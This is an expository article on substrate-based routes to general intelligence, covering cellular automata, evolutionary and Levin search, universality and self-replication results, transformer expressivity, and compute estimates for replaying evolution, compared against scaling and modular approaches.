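# Substrate-based routes to general intelligence compared with task-specific, modular and scaled models

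## What a substrate for intelligence is, and what it is compared with

In artificial intelligence research, a substrate is a general medium that changes by fixed rules and in which different behaviours can arise without anyone designing them. Some researchers hope to reach general intelligence by building a very simple substrate and using evolution or training to produce intelligent behaviour in it. Most researchers instead train one very large neural network on as much data as they can get, build a separate model for each kind of problem, or join specialised parts into a bigger system.

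*Emergent Models* (Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest current statement of the substrate proposal. One of its models, a small example of the idea, is a long row of cells, each white, black, red or blue. At each step all the cells change at once, and a fixed table determines each cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. A pattern of coloured cells sits at the left end of the row. To enter the number 10, the experimenter colours one cell red, ten places to the right of a fixed origin. The row then updates repeatedly until at least half of the non-white cells are blue. The output is the distance from the origin to the rightmost red cell at that point, which is 20 in the run the paper illustrates.

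An automated search tried different tables and starting patterns for that row and kept the ones whose answers were closest to correct, without anyone writing a doubling procedure into it.

The table is the *update rule*, which turns one state of the substrate into the next. The starting pattern is the *program*. Like an ordinary program, it directs what the substrate computes, but a search finds it instead of a person writing it. The *interface* is the set of conventions for encoding inputs and decoding outputs. A row or grid of cells that all follow one local rule is a *cellular automaton*. John von Neumann designed a self-copying machine in this kind of medium. In symbols, the program p and the encoded input E(x) combine into a starting state, s(0) = p ⊕ E(x), where ⊕ can be as simple as overwriting some cells. The update rule f then acts repeatedly, s(t+1) = f(s(t)), until a halting condition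 holds at some step T, and a decoder D reads the answer, y = D(s(T)).

### One rule worked by hand

Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, gives an automaton small enough to run on paper. Each cell holds 0 or 1. A cell holds 1 at the next step in only two situations: when it and both its neighbours hold 1 (the pattern 111), or when it holds 1 and both neighbours hold 0 (the pattern 010). In the other six situations it becomes 0. Start with five 1s in a row of 0s:

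```
start    0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 0
step 1   0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
step 2   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 3   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
```

At step 1, the leftmost 1 has the neighbourhood 011 and the rightmost has 110, so both become 0, while the three in the middle have 111 and stay. Step 2 removes the ends of the shorter block, leaving a single 1, which has the neighbourhood 010 and never changes. A block of four shrinks to two and then to nothing, since the last two cells are both ends. So if the input is the number of 1s at the start and the output is the number left at the end, the row computes whether the input is odd.

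So far this automaton has no program, because the input fills the whole starting state. If we place an extra 1 directly to the left of the input, an input of five makes a block of six, which shrinks to four, two and then zero. An input of four makes a block of five, which shrinks to a single cell. The rule and the interface are the same as before, but the extra cell in the starting state makes the automaton give 1 for even numbers instead of odd ones.

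In the same example, a 0 never turns into a 1, so the number of 1s cannot grow. If the program contains k of them, the answer to an input x is at most x + k, so no finite program can make this substrate double every number. More generally, Bocchese and colleagues point out that a search can only find functions that the model can express. Other rules allow far more. Wolfram Science shows an automaton that squares numbers, turning 5 black cells into a block of 25. The most capable rules have *universality*, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. *Latent universality* is the stricter case in which the rule and the interface stay fixed and only the program changes from task to task.

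### How a search finds the program

Developers train large neural networks with gradients. They calculate how a tiny change to each adjustable number in the network would alter the error, move all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeat. This method needs an error that varies smoothly. Entries in a table of colours can't change by tiny amounts, and one altered entry can wreck every later step, so Bocchese and colleagues use *evolutionary search*. They score a population of candidates, keep the better ones, copy them with random changes, combine parts of different candidates, and score again.

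Evolutionary search has less information to work with than gradient-based training, because a score only measures how well a whole candidate did, while a gradient gives a direction for every adjustable number at once. The four-colour table above has 64 entries, of which the researchers set four in advance. That leaves 4 to the power 60 possible tables, about 10 to the power 36, for a model that only does small sums, and this doesn't count the possible starting patterns. Voss (2002), in *Essentials of general intelligence*, rejected evolution as a design method for much the same reason, calling it extremely inefficient in nature as well as in computers. He added that its products are opaque.

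Some supporters of substrates object to the scoring itself. Gregor and Besse (2021), in *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, argue that a population bred towards one target ends as minor variations on the best solution, whereas natural evolution has no target and sustains a huge variety of organisms at once. They also doubt that anyone could write the target down. If animals were rewarded for each birth, for example, a predator might do best by killing its offspring to make room for more. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, goes further and proposes a theoretical design with no error score. Small computing units compete for a limited supply of computational energy and dissolve when they run out, while the researcher, whom Zare compares to a forester, tends the conditions they grow in. Zare expects this to prevent systems from exploiting flaws in their reward, but that seems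 premature. He grants that the energy equation is itself a designed criterion of selection, and a unit that survives well under it need not be good at anything people want. The researcher still faces the difficulty of specifying what they want, but in designing the world rather than the score.

### What would count as general intelligence

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition suits a comparison of routes because it does not depend on how the agent was built. By this measure, a row of cells that tests for odd numbers is still far from general intelligence.

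In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter consider a rival definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, and they judge the mention of resources "either superfluous, or wrong". Leaving resources out may be fine for a theory of ideal agents, but resources are most of the problem in a search through substrate programs, since a blind search with unlimited time would eventually reach a suitable program in any universal substrate.

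*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares several other definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's concerns systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Google's concerns most cognitive tasks, and the researcher François Chollet's concerns how efficiently a system learns new skills. Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which definition is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, those systems could qualify under definitions that measure performance, but not under definitions based on psychological profile or skill acquisition. Similarly, a small substrate that learned new tasks from a handful of examples would do well by Chollet's measure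 but might not meet OpenAI's definition.

### Three things researchers call a substrate

The word has drifted, and claims about one sort of substrate often do not carry over to another.

A substrate, in the oldest sense of the term, is an artificial physics. Examples are cellular automata and program soups, in which short computer programs share a memory, copy themselves and compete for space. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike processes in man-made systems, sort their media into soft (software), hard (robots) and wet (chemistry or living cells). The elements in all of these are simple, or at least contain no information about the task.

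Gregor and Besse wanted elements that can already learn, so they put a small neural network at every point of a grid, up to 400 points on a side. Each network acts on its neighbours and, in the ideal version, can even rewrite their connections if it has enough energy. They moved away from plain cellular automata because, although researchers had found simple patterns that copy themselves, rules that yield copying together with variation and heredity had proved hard to find, and intelligence seemed even harder to reach. Starting from networks brings intelligence closer, but it builds in much of what is supposed to emerge in the pure version of the proposal. *Neural cellular automata* are intermediate between the two designs, keeping the grid and neighbourhoods of plain cellular automata but using a small trained neural network as the update rule.

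The newest use of the term is quite different. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2025) calls a pretrained large language model the substrate, meaning a store of learned patterns on which a separate layer for checking, memory and control should sit. Najarro and colleagues likewise treat populations of language-model agents as a new substrate for artificial life. These substrates have been trained on an enormous amount of human text before anything emerges in them, so they are products of scaling, and their successes count as evidence for large models. The substrates that offer an alternative to scaling are artificial physics and grids of small learners.

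### The routes it competes with

A task-specific model handles one kind of problem. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* gives translation, protein structure prediction and game play as examples, and notes that such a system cannot apply what it has learned to other problems. A narrow system may still suit someone who needs only one task, because generality can reduce performance on that task. Voss remarks that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, would not have won, other things being equal, if its designers had also made it learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients.

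A modular system joins specialised parts through designed connections or a coordinator. Voss's own plan was modular. He thought general intelligence rests on a limited number of closely integrated basic components that engineers can build directly. Current versions surround a language model with planning loops, tools and external memory, and Chang's control layer is a design of this kind. The designer sets the boundaries between parts, whereas in a substrate they would have to form by themselves.

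Scaling means improving one general-purpose model by adding computing power, data and parameters. IEEE credits it with the broadest gains in capability to date. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained the reasoning to Patel in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks clever new techniques matter little and a few things matter a great deal: the amount of computing, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any size, and numerical stability. He credits broader data with much of the improvement in early language models. By his account, GPT-1 was trained on a narrow range of literary text and generalised poorly to other kinds of writing, and generalisation appeared when GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of internet text.

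### The argument for growing intelligence

The best-known case for letting an algorithm produce intelligence is Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*. He describes most machine-learning research as a "manual" path, in which researchers find the building blocks of intelligence one by one and trust that some group will later fit them together. He doubts that this last step will work, because a block that helps in one combination may do harm in another. Even the ambitious attempts he knew of had combined only about six to thirteen blocks, while a full system might need dozens or hundreds. The other path is an AI-generating algorithm, which learns the architecture, the learning method and the training environments.

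Clune gives two reasons for expecting the approach to work. The first is that learned solutions have kept replacing hand-made ones. In computer vision, researchers first programmed the whole system, then designed features by hand and let a learning algorithm use them, and from about 2012 let the system learn everything. The second is that the approach has already succeeded once, since Darwinian evolution began with simple replicators and produced the human mind. He concedes that evolution took "unfathomable amounts of computation".

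Clune's argument supports substrates less than it may appear to, because his algorithm can start from neural networks and other ready-made materials. It favours automatic discovery in general and gives little support to tiny local rules in particular. Scaling also doesn't fit neatly on either side of his contrast. A large language model contains pieces from his list that people invented by hand, such as attention and normalisation, but its abilities come from training, and no one put them together one at a time.

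Supporters also like to cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which has the same problem. Sutton concluded from seventy years of research that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. Massive search won at chess, search combined with learning by self-play won at Go, and general methods also won in speech recognition and vision. He wrote that researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture the complexity of the world. Bocchese and colleagues open with this lesson and use it to motivate a search for simple, general media on which evolution can work. But Amodei told Patel that his own scaling hypothesis, written down in 2017, is basically the same as Sutton's.

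Sutton does not fully support either side. Speaking to Patel in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he agreed that language models use massive computation but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. This lends substrates only limited support, because the alternative he wants is an agent with a goal and a reward. He said that without a goal there is no sense of better or worse, a view that is hard to reconcile with evolution that has no objective. The Bitter Lesson gives a test that any route can try to pass, which is whether ability keeps increasing with more computing. Amodei can point to gains that continue as training grows, in language and now in reinforcement learning. Supporters of substrates need to show that their own systems keep improving in the same way.

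The claims made for emergent models have become more modest. In April 2025 a post on ResearchHub, *Emergent Models* (2025), introduced the idea as "a possible road to AGI", with a warning that the post contained unverified hypotheses. It announced a theoretical demonstration that such models have "Universal Meta-Learning capabilities", meaning that they could rewrite their own state and so learn how to learn. By August 2026 Bocchese and colleagues described this self-improvement as a speculative conjecture and wrote that their work "does not propose a competitive architecture".

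## What computation theory proves about substrates

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table that determines the head's next move. He showed that one such machine, a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that Turing machines can carry out any step-by-step procedure. A substrate is universal if some arrangement of its cells can imitate a universal Turing machine.

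Very simple rules are enough for universal computation. In Rule 110, each cell in a row holds 0 or 1. A cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours hold 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour both hold 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. A lone 1 grows leftwards into 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and then 110001, and longer rows fill with small patterns that travel and collide. Matthew Cook proved that the rule is universal by using the travelling patterns as symbols.

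*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) presents the proof that Rule 110 is computationally universal as a series of translations. The proof first translates an ordinary Turing machine into one whose head moves only clockwise around a circular tape. It then translates that machine into a cyclic tag system, which repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a string and, if that symbol was a 1, appends the next entry from a circular list. Collisions in Rule 110 reproduce these deletions and additions. Translating into and out of Rule 110 takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

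John Conway's Game of Life runs on a square grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Small clusters called gliders move across the grid, and Paul Rendell built a universal Turing machine out of patterns like these. Strictly, universality requires unlimited memory, which in Life means an unlimited supply of cells, so no finite grid or physical computer is universal.

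### Why a learning model also needs a fixed interface

It is easy to credit a substrate with a computation that the encoder or decoder performs. Suppose an encoder doubles each number before writing it into a row of cells whose values then stay fixed. The output is twice the input, but the encoder did the doubling. Cotler and colleagues therefore require the encoder and decoder to be computationally simpler than the computation attributed to the substrate. Earlier universality proofs often left the encoder and decoder implicit, and nobody had analysed how much computation they required for Rule 110.

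A learning model needs a stricter condition. No one knows the target function during training, so nothing about it can go into the interface. Bocchese and colleagues conclude that everything specific to a task must be in the program. They also want the encoder to work without information about the program, because otherwise each change the search makes to the program could require a new way of encoding the inputs.

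They describe a model by six components, M = (S, f, H, E, D, ⊕). The automaton that tests for odd numbers by trimming both ends of a block of 1s has all of them:

```
S   the possible states: all rows of 0s and 1s
f   the update rule: 111 and 010 give 1, everything else gives 0
H   the halting test: stop when at most one cell holds 1
E   the encoder: write x ones in a row, starting at a fixed cell
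D   the decoder: count the ones that remain
⊕   the combination: put a 1 wherever the program or the input has one
```

The program p is a further state from S, here either a blank row or the extra 1 to the left of the input that turns the test for odd numbers into a test for even ones. With the extra 1 and an input of 5, the halting test succeeds at step 3, and the decoder returns 0, because 5 is not even. The whole run fits into one formula:

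```
Φp(x) = D( f^T ( p ⊕ E(x) ) )
```

where f^T means applying the rule T times, until the halting test succeeds. If it never does, the output is undefined. Users can avoid endless runs by capping the number of steps, but a capped model can express fewer functions.

Bocchese and colleagues count a model as computing a function only if it is right on every input in the function's domain. This is stricter than the usual requirement in machine learning. The standard approximation theorems for feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, guarantee a close fit only over a bounded range of inputs.

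### The latent universality theorem

Bocchese and colleagues prove that there is a model, with unlimited cells and a finite number of values per cell, that can compute every computable function from binary strings to binary strings when only the program changes. Each program is finite, so beyond some point all its cells are blank.

The proof is short. Let g be any computable function. By definition some Turing machine, call it G, computes g. Now choose a universal Turing machine that keeps the description of the machine it imitates in one region of its tape and the data in another, and use this universal machine as the substrate. Its tape starts like this:

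```
1 0 1 1 0 0 1   #   1 1 0 1   _ _ _ _ ...
program             input     blank
```

The program is the description of G, the encoder copies the input x onto the tape unchanged, and ⊕ places the program to the left of x with a separator between them. The universal machine simulates G on x. If G halts, the universal machine halts too, and the decoder reads g(x) off the tape. Computing a different function requires changing only the program.

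This restates Turing's result in machine learning terms, and Bocchese and colleagues do not present it as new computability theory. It also proves less about substrates than it might seem to, because in their construction the model has to locate the head anywhere on the tape in a single step, which is not a local operation. The substrate in the basic proof therefore lacks locality, the feature that makes cellular automata interesting.

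A separate lemma for the Game of Life fills this gap, because Rendell's machine keeps its program and data in different parts of the grid and runs on a purely local rule. Rule 110 is not currently known to qualify, because the theorem requires a finite program on a blank background and Cook's construction needs an infinite repeating pattern around the working region. None of the models Bocchese and colleagues trained is known to be latent-universal, and none of their experimental claims depends on the theorem.

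### What it costs to search for a program

If every computable function has a finite program, a search can find a program for any of them. Bocchese and colleagues call this the searchability lemma. Finite binary strings can be listed in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on), and a search down the list will eventually reach a program for the desired function. Randomly sampling strings of varying length will eventually find one too.

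The lemma gives no limit on how long this takes, as they acknowledge. Some programs never halt, so a search that runs each one to the end before starting the next will get stuck. A search could also reach the right program without any way to confirm that it is right, because a finite set of training examples can rule out wrong programs but can't establish that a program is right on every untested input.

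In 1973, Leonid Levin published a method that handles programs that never halt and quantifies the extra running time. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces it with two algorithms. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both in parallel at half speed and wait at most twice as long as the faster one needs alone. Levin's universal search extends this to all programs at once, giving a program of length L bits a 2^−L share of the running time, so each extra bit halves the share.

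*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version of Levin search for an ordinary computer. It works in rounds with budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 steps and so on, and in each round a program of length L runs for at most the budget times 2^−L steps. Suppose the only program that solves the problem is 3 bits long and needs 8 steps, including the time to check its answer. It receives one eighth of each budget, so it first gets 8 steps in the round with a budget of 64. By the end of that round, the search has used at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps. Chedid's bound, 2^(L+1) times the running time of the solution, is 128 steps in this example.

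That is cheap, but the cost doubles with every bit:

| Length of the shortest solution | Its running time | Bound on the search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 8 steps | 128 steps |
| 20 bits | 1,000 steps | about 2 billion steps |
| 100 bits | 1,000 steps | about 2.5 × 10^33 steps |

A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 80 million years for the last row, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text.

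The method is optimal in theory up to a constant factor, since 2^(L+1) does not depend on the size of the problem instance, but such optimality can have little practical value. For example, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time method exists for the NP-complete problems, the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check. If one does, Levin's search already qualifies, but its constant is far too large for practical use.

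Universal search also needs a fast way to check answers. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) gives matrix multiplication as a case where it fails, because checking a product takes about as long as computing it with the best method he knew. His algorithm avoids this check by searching through proofs that a program is correct. It runs at most about five times slower than the fastest program with a provable and quickly computable time limit, but only after a start-up time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Hutter concedes that it does not help with poorly specified problems. Those include much of what people want from general intelligence, since no one has a formal specification of a good conversation or a sensible business plan.

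These figures are a worst case for substrates. The free entries of the four-colour table in *Emergent Models* come to 120 bits, far too many for a blind search, yet evolutionary search found tables that do simple sums. Many different tables may do the same job, and a nearly correct table scores better than a useless one, so the search has guidance that Levin's method does not use. Experiments are needed to find out whether this guidance remains available as tasks get harder, since neither the theorem nor the lemma covers that question.

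The other way to reduce the computation is to reuse earlier solutions. Chedid credits Ray Solomonoff with the idea of writing new programs as lists of references to these solutions. If a 100-bit program can be written as three references of 10 bits each, the exponent falls by 70 and the search takes about 10^21 times less computation. Solomonoff thought that machines would need to reuse solutions in this way to solve problems as people do.

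### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, show that all learners do equally well on unseen inputs, on average, if every possible function is equally likely. This can look like a proof that general learners are impossible. For example, there are 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four inputs. Once a learner has seen the answers for three inputs, two functions remain possible, one that gives 0 for the last input and one that gives 1. Any guess is right for one and wrong for the other, so if all 16 functions are equally likely, every learner's average score on the unseen input is exactly half. Similarly, averaged over all possible ways of scoring the candidates in a search, a method that moves towards better scores does no better than one that moves towards worse ones, as long as neither tries the same candidate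 twice.

The no-free-lunch theorems depend almost entirely on the assumption that all functions are equally likely, which is a strange description of the world. There are 2^1,048,576 yes-or-no functions on 20-bit inputs, and fewer than 2^1,001 of them can have a program of 1,000 bits or less. Almost all the functions the theorems average over are therefore patternless tables that no one would ever want to learn. If the tasks people care about mostly follow compact rules, a learner that prefers short programs can beat its rivals on all of them and do worse only on the patternless tables. The theorems therefore allow a learner that is good at everything people do, even though they rule out one that is best on every conceivable problem.

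A substrate needs both expressive power and a bias towards the right programs among the many that fit the training data. Bocchese and colleagues conjecture that small rules applied many times have such a bias, because a short description that has to run for a long time cannot just store the examples. They expect this to help where a compact rule generates the data, but not with factual knowledge, which is hard to compress and has to be stored somewhere. They also suspect that the same property makes these systems harder to train, since a small change to a rule compounds each time the rule is applied. They call their evidence for both halves of the conjecture partial.

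### Universality does not guarantee self-replication

Many supporters of substrates want evolution to happen inside the medium, which requires patterns that copy themselves. John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a cellular automaton can contain such a pattern. Each cell in his grid can be in one of 29 states, and later estimates of the machine's size range from 50,000 to 200,000 cells. The machine uses a constructing arm to build the offspring described on its tape, then copies the tape into the offspring. When the tape describes the whole machine, the result is a complete copy. Von Neumann separated these two uses of the description, as instructions and as something to copy, before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

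His machine could also carry out any computation, so it was natural to suppose that any universal substrate can host self-replicators. Quines, programs that print their own source code, are a small version of the idea, and every universal programming language has them.

Cotler and colleagues proved that the supposition is false. They start by distinguishing two properties that people often confuse. A cellular automaton has *local universality* if it can run a universal Turing machine inside a bounded region that grows as the machine uses more tape. It has *global universality* if it can simulate every other cellular automaton of the same or lower dimension across the entire infinite grid, using a block of its own cells to represent each cell of the other automaton.

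The Game of Life can run a universal Turing machine and can also simulate any other two-dimensional cellular automaton. The second property is strictly stronger. Some reversible automata, which can run backwards as well as forwards, can run a universal Turing machine, but no reversible automaton can simulate an automaton that destroys information.

Self-replication falls strictly between the two:

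```
globally universal  ⊂  supports universal self-replicators  ⊂  locally universal
```

Each class in this chain is strictly contained in the one to its right. Cotler and colleagues designed a one-dimensional automaton called "non-talking heads" to show that local universality is not enough. Each cell holds a tape symbol, an arrow, and either a Turing machine head or nothing. A single head on a fresh tape behaves exactly like a universal Turing machine, so the automaton can compute anything computable.

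Two restrictions keep heads apart. First, if two heads come to occupy adjacent cells, both halt permanently. Second, a head leaving a cell marks it with an arrow in the direction it moved, and a head may enter a marked cell only from the side the arrow points to. A head can therefore always retrace its own path. But if a second head started to the left of the first and moved further left, its starting cell has a left-pointing arrow, so the first head halts when it tries to enter that cell from the right. As a result, no head ever gets past the cell where its neighbour started.

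Cotler and colleagues define replication broadly, as a pattern that changes over at least two time steps and whose number of copies keeps growing. Even so, the non-talking heads automaton has no such pattern, because cells change only where there is a head, and no head can build another or recruit an existing one. A head can copy any stretch of tape, including a description of itself, but nothing reads the copy. Quines are a poor guide for the same reason, since a quine copies a program's text but not the computer that runs it. The same reservation applies to self-replicators in program soups, where the interpreter that executes the programs does most of the construction.

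The right-hand half of the chain is more secure than the left-hand half. No one has a complete definition of a universal self-replicator, and Cotler and colleagues give only conditions that any definition should meet. Their automaton fails a minimal condition, so a stricter definition would also exclude it. The left-hand half, the claim that every globally universal automaton supports self-replicators, relies partly on their view of what a good definition should include.

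A proof that a substrate is universal does not guarantee that it supports self-replication. This matters for proposals like Zare's or Gregor and Besse's, in which units persist or spread by their own activity. It matters less for *Emergent Models*, in which an outside program copies and mutates the candidates, so the substrate doesn't have to. The question is open even for Rule 110, although Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it does support universal self-replicators. They also suspect that universality may be rare among cellular automata with many states or large neighbourhoods. If so, a rule picked at random from these automata is unlikely to be universal. No general procedure can determine whether a given automaton is globally universal.

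### From universality to intelligence

The theoretical case for substrates is that intelligent behaviour is some kind of computation and a universal substrate can perform any computation, so some program would make the substrate intelligent, and a search might find it. If the premise about intelligence is true, such a program exists. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that universality is not very hard to achieve, and that most general-purpose programming languages have it. By the same reasoning, some Python program would be intelligent, but knowing that it exists has been little help in writing it.

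Large language models can be universal too, under certain assumptions. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers and produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what is known about what they can compute. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can compute only what a constant-depth circuit can, which is far short of universality. If it can write out intermediate steps before answering, known as chain of thought, it can compute more as the number of steps grows, and with unlimited steps it can imitate any Turing machine.

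The intermediate text serves as the tape. For each step of the Turing machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the most recent earlier step when the head was there, and reads the symbol the machine wrote at that step.

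*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides a close counterpart to latent universality by constructing one transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function when only the prompt changes. The prompt encodes a list of simple instructions for moving along two tapes and reading and writing on them. The input follows the prompt, so the layout is again that of the "program # input" tape. The same fixed procedures convert inputs to tokens and extract the answer for every function. They run in time proportional to the length of what they convert, so they can't be doing the computation in the transformer's place.

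These results depend on the assumed numerical precision. Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, with a number of digits that grows slowly as inputs and computations get longer. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with a fixed number of digits is not universal over inputs of unlimited length, even with chain of thought. As inputs get longer, the codes that mark each token's position start to repeat, and the weights on individual tokens shrink until they round to zero. Such a transformer cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length.

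Qiao and colleagues found that, even with infinite precision, the effect of changing one earlier token shrinks towards zero as the input gets longer, so no fixed transformer can keep its answers above a set level of confidence. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that low-precision networks have to grow with the length of the computation, but their depth and width need to increase only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

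Cellular automata gain memory by adding cells, without changing the rule or the number of values per cell. This gives them an advantage only over transformers that have no external memory. Qiao and colleagues also proved that an agent made of fixed-precision transformers, an external memory and simple tools is universal. Current AI systems often work in roughly this way.

The most damaging result for the argument is that networks with random weights can be computationally universal. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) started from a universal system with 1,857 rules, each of which replaces a pair of symbols with one or two others. They found a prompt that made Llama 4, a trained language model, follow every rule correctly. They then took networks with random weights and trained only a codebook that translates the system's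 symbols into inputs for the network and back. Above a certain minimum size, these networks also followed all 1,857 rules, which makes them universal when they have an unlimited string to read from and write to.

Fitting the codebook to the network partly replaces training, but the codebook only renames symbols one at a time, and the network still has to compute what each pair produces. A random network of this kind can in principle run any algorithm, but it can't answer a simple question in English. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds no computational power but improves "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that gets the desired behaviour.

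*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) gives a formula for how much training can speed up the search for a solution. The logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. If they share 70 bits, the search can be up to 2^70 times faster, the same speed-up as in the example of Solomonoff's references. A language model trained on a large part of the internet shares information with a great many tasks. A substrate that starts from a blank grid and a random program shares none, unless its designer has put some into the rule.

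Even among universal media, the choice of medium affects how hard a program is to find. Any universal medium can run another's programs by first loading a translator, so the shortest program for a task is longer in one medium than in another by at most the length of the translator. In theoretical work this difference is a harmless constant. In a blind search, however, the number of programs to try grows exponentially with program length, so a 300-bit translator can multiply that number by about 10^90.

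The proof that the Game of Life is latent-universal uses a starting pattern that contains Rendell's entire Turing machine. A search that followed the same route would have to find a working computer before it could begin on the task.

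## Evolution and brains as evidence that the route can work

Evolution produced human intelligence in a medium that nobody designed for the purpose. The laws of physics are fixed and contain nothing about minds, and natural selection has no plan. Clune treats this outcome as proof that an algorithm can generate general intelligence, and Hans Moravec made a similar argument in the 1970s.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution is a sign that the problem is not too difficult, so engineers should be able to solve it by some method of their own. In the second, evolutionary search itself should produce results comparable to nature's once computers can match the amount of selection that occurred in nature. Substrate research relies mostly on the second version because it uses evolutionary search.

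If brains are physical, it is hard to deny that some medium with fixed local rules can support intelligence. But the route could still be impractical, either because the search takes more computation than anyone will ever have or because life on Earth was extremely lucky.

### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom start their estimate with insects, which dominate the mass of land animals and number about 10^19 at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, insects have 10^24 neurons in total. They multiply this by ten to include all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals. Simulating a neuron takes between about one operation (a single addition or multiplication) per second, in models that lump neurons together, and about 10^10 in the most detailed models. They conclude that replaying a billion years of evolution in one year would need a computer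 that performs between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The lower figure seems to be an error, since 10^25 neurons at one operation per second, sped up a billion times, require 10^34. With that correction, the whole year would take between about 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 operations.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached a similar figure using a different animal. She assumed that our average ancestor since the first neurons was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. If 10^21 such animals were alive at once, each performing 10,000 operations per second, they would perform 10^41 operations in 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years). Ahuja and Schmidt, in the draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, started with the energy that Earth receives from the Sun and converted it into operations. They got an upper bound of 6 × 10^40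 using the efficiency of the human brain, and 2 × 10^40 using that of the whole body. These figures agree more closely than one would expect from such rough assumptions.

The largest known training runs are tiny by comparison. In December 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate for any AI model was about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although many of the newest leading models had no estimate. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations.

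| Estimate | Operations to repeat evolution | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, efficiency of the body | 2 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 10^14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, simplest neurons, corrected | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^24 |

If the largest runs grew 4.3-fold a year, the rate for notable models since 2010, they would reach 10^41 operations in about 22 years. That is hard to believe, because even with chips that performed ten trillion operations per joule, a run of that size would use more than ten million years' worth of the world's present energy consumption.

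Cotra meant her figure as an upper bound, and language models have since acquired a great deal of skill with far less compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers her overall forecast, which centred on the 2050s, no longer plausible. But language models learn from human writing, so they benefit from the results of evolution without repeating it, while a substrate that starts from nothing does not have that help.

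### Which parts of evolution could be skipped

Shulman and Bostrom expect artificial evolution to be much more efficient than natural evolution. Computers run on electricity, so nobody needs to evolve the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, which may have taken up a large part of the selection in Earth's history. Much other selection, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, had nothing to do with intelligence. Some selection worked against intelligence, because big brains use a lot of energy and can delay maturity. An engineer could select directly for problem-solving, gradually make the tests harder, and step in when a population gets stuck.

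They cannot say how much computation this would save, and consider 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) all possible. Getting from 10^41 down to the amount used to train GPT-6 Astra would require a saving of 14 orders of magnitude. Artificial evolution is therefore either feasible today or out of reach for the foreseeable future, depending on which guess is right.

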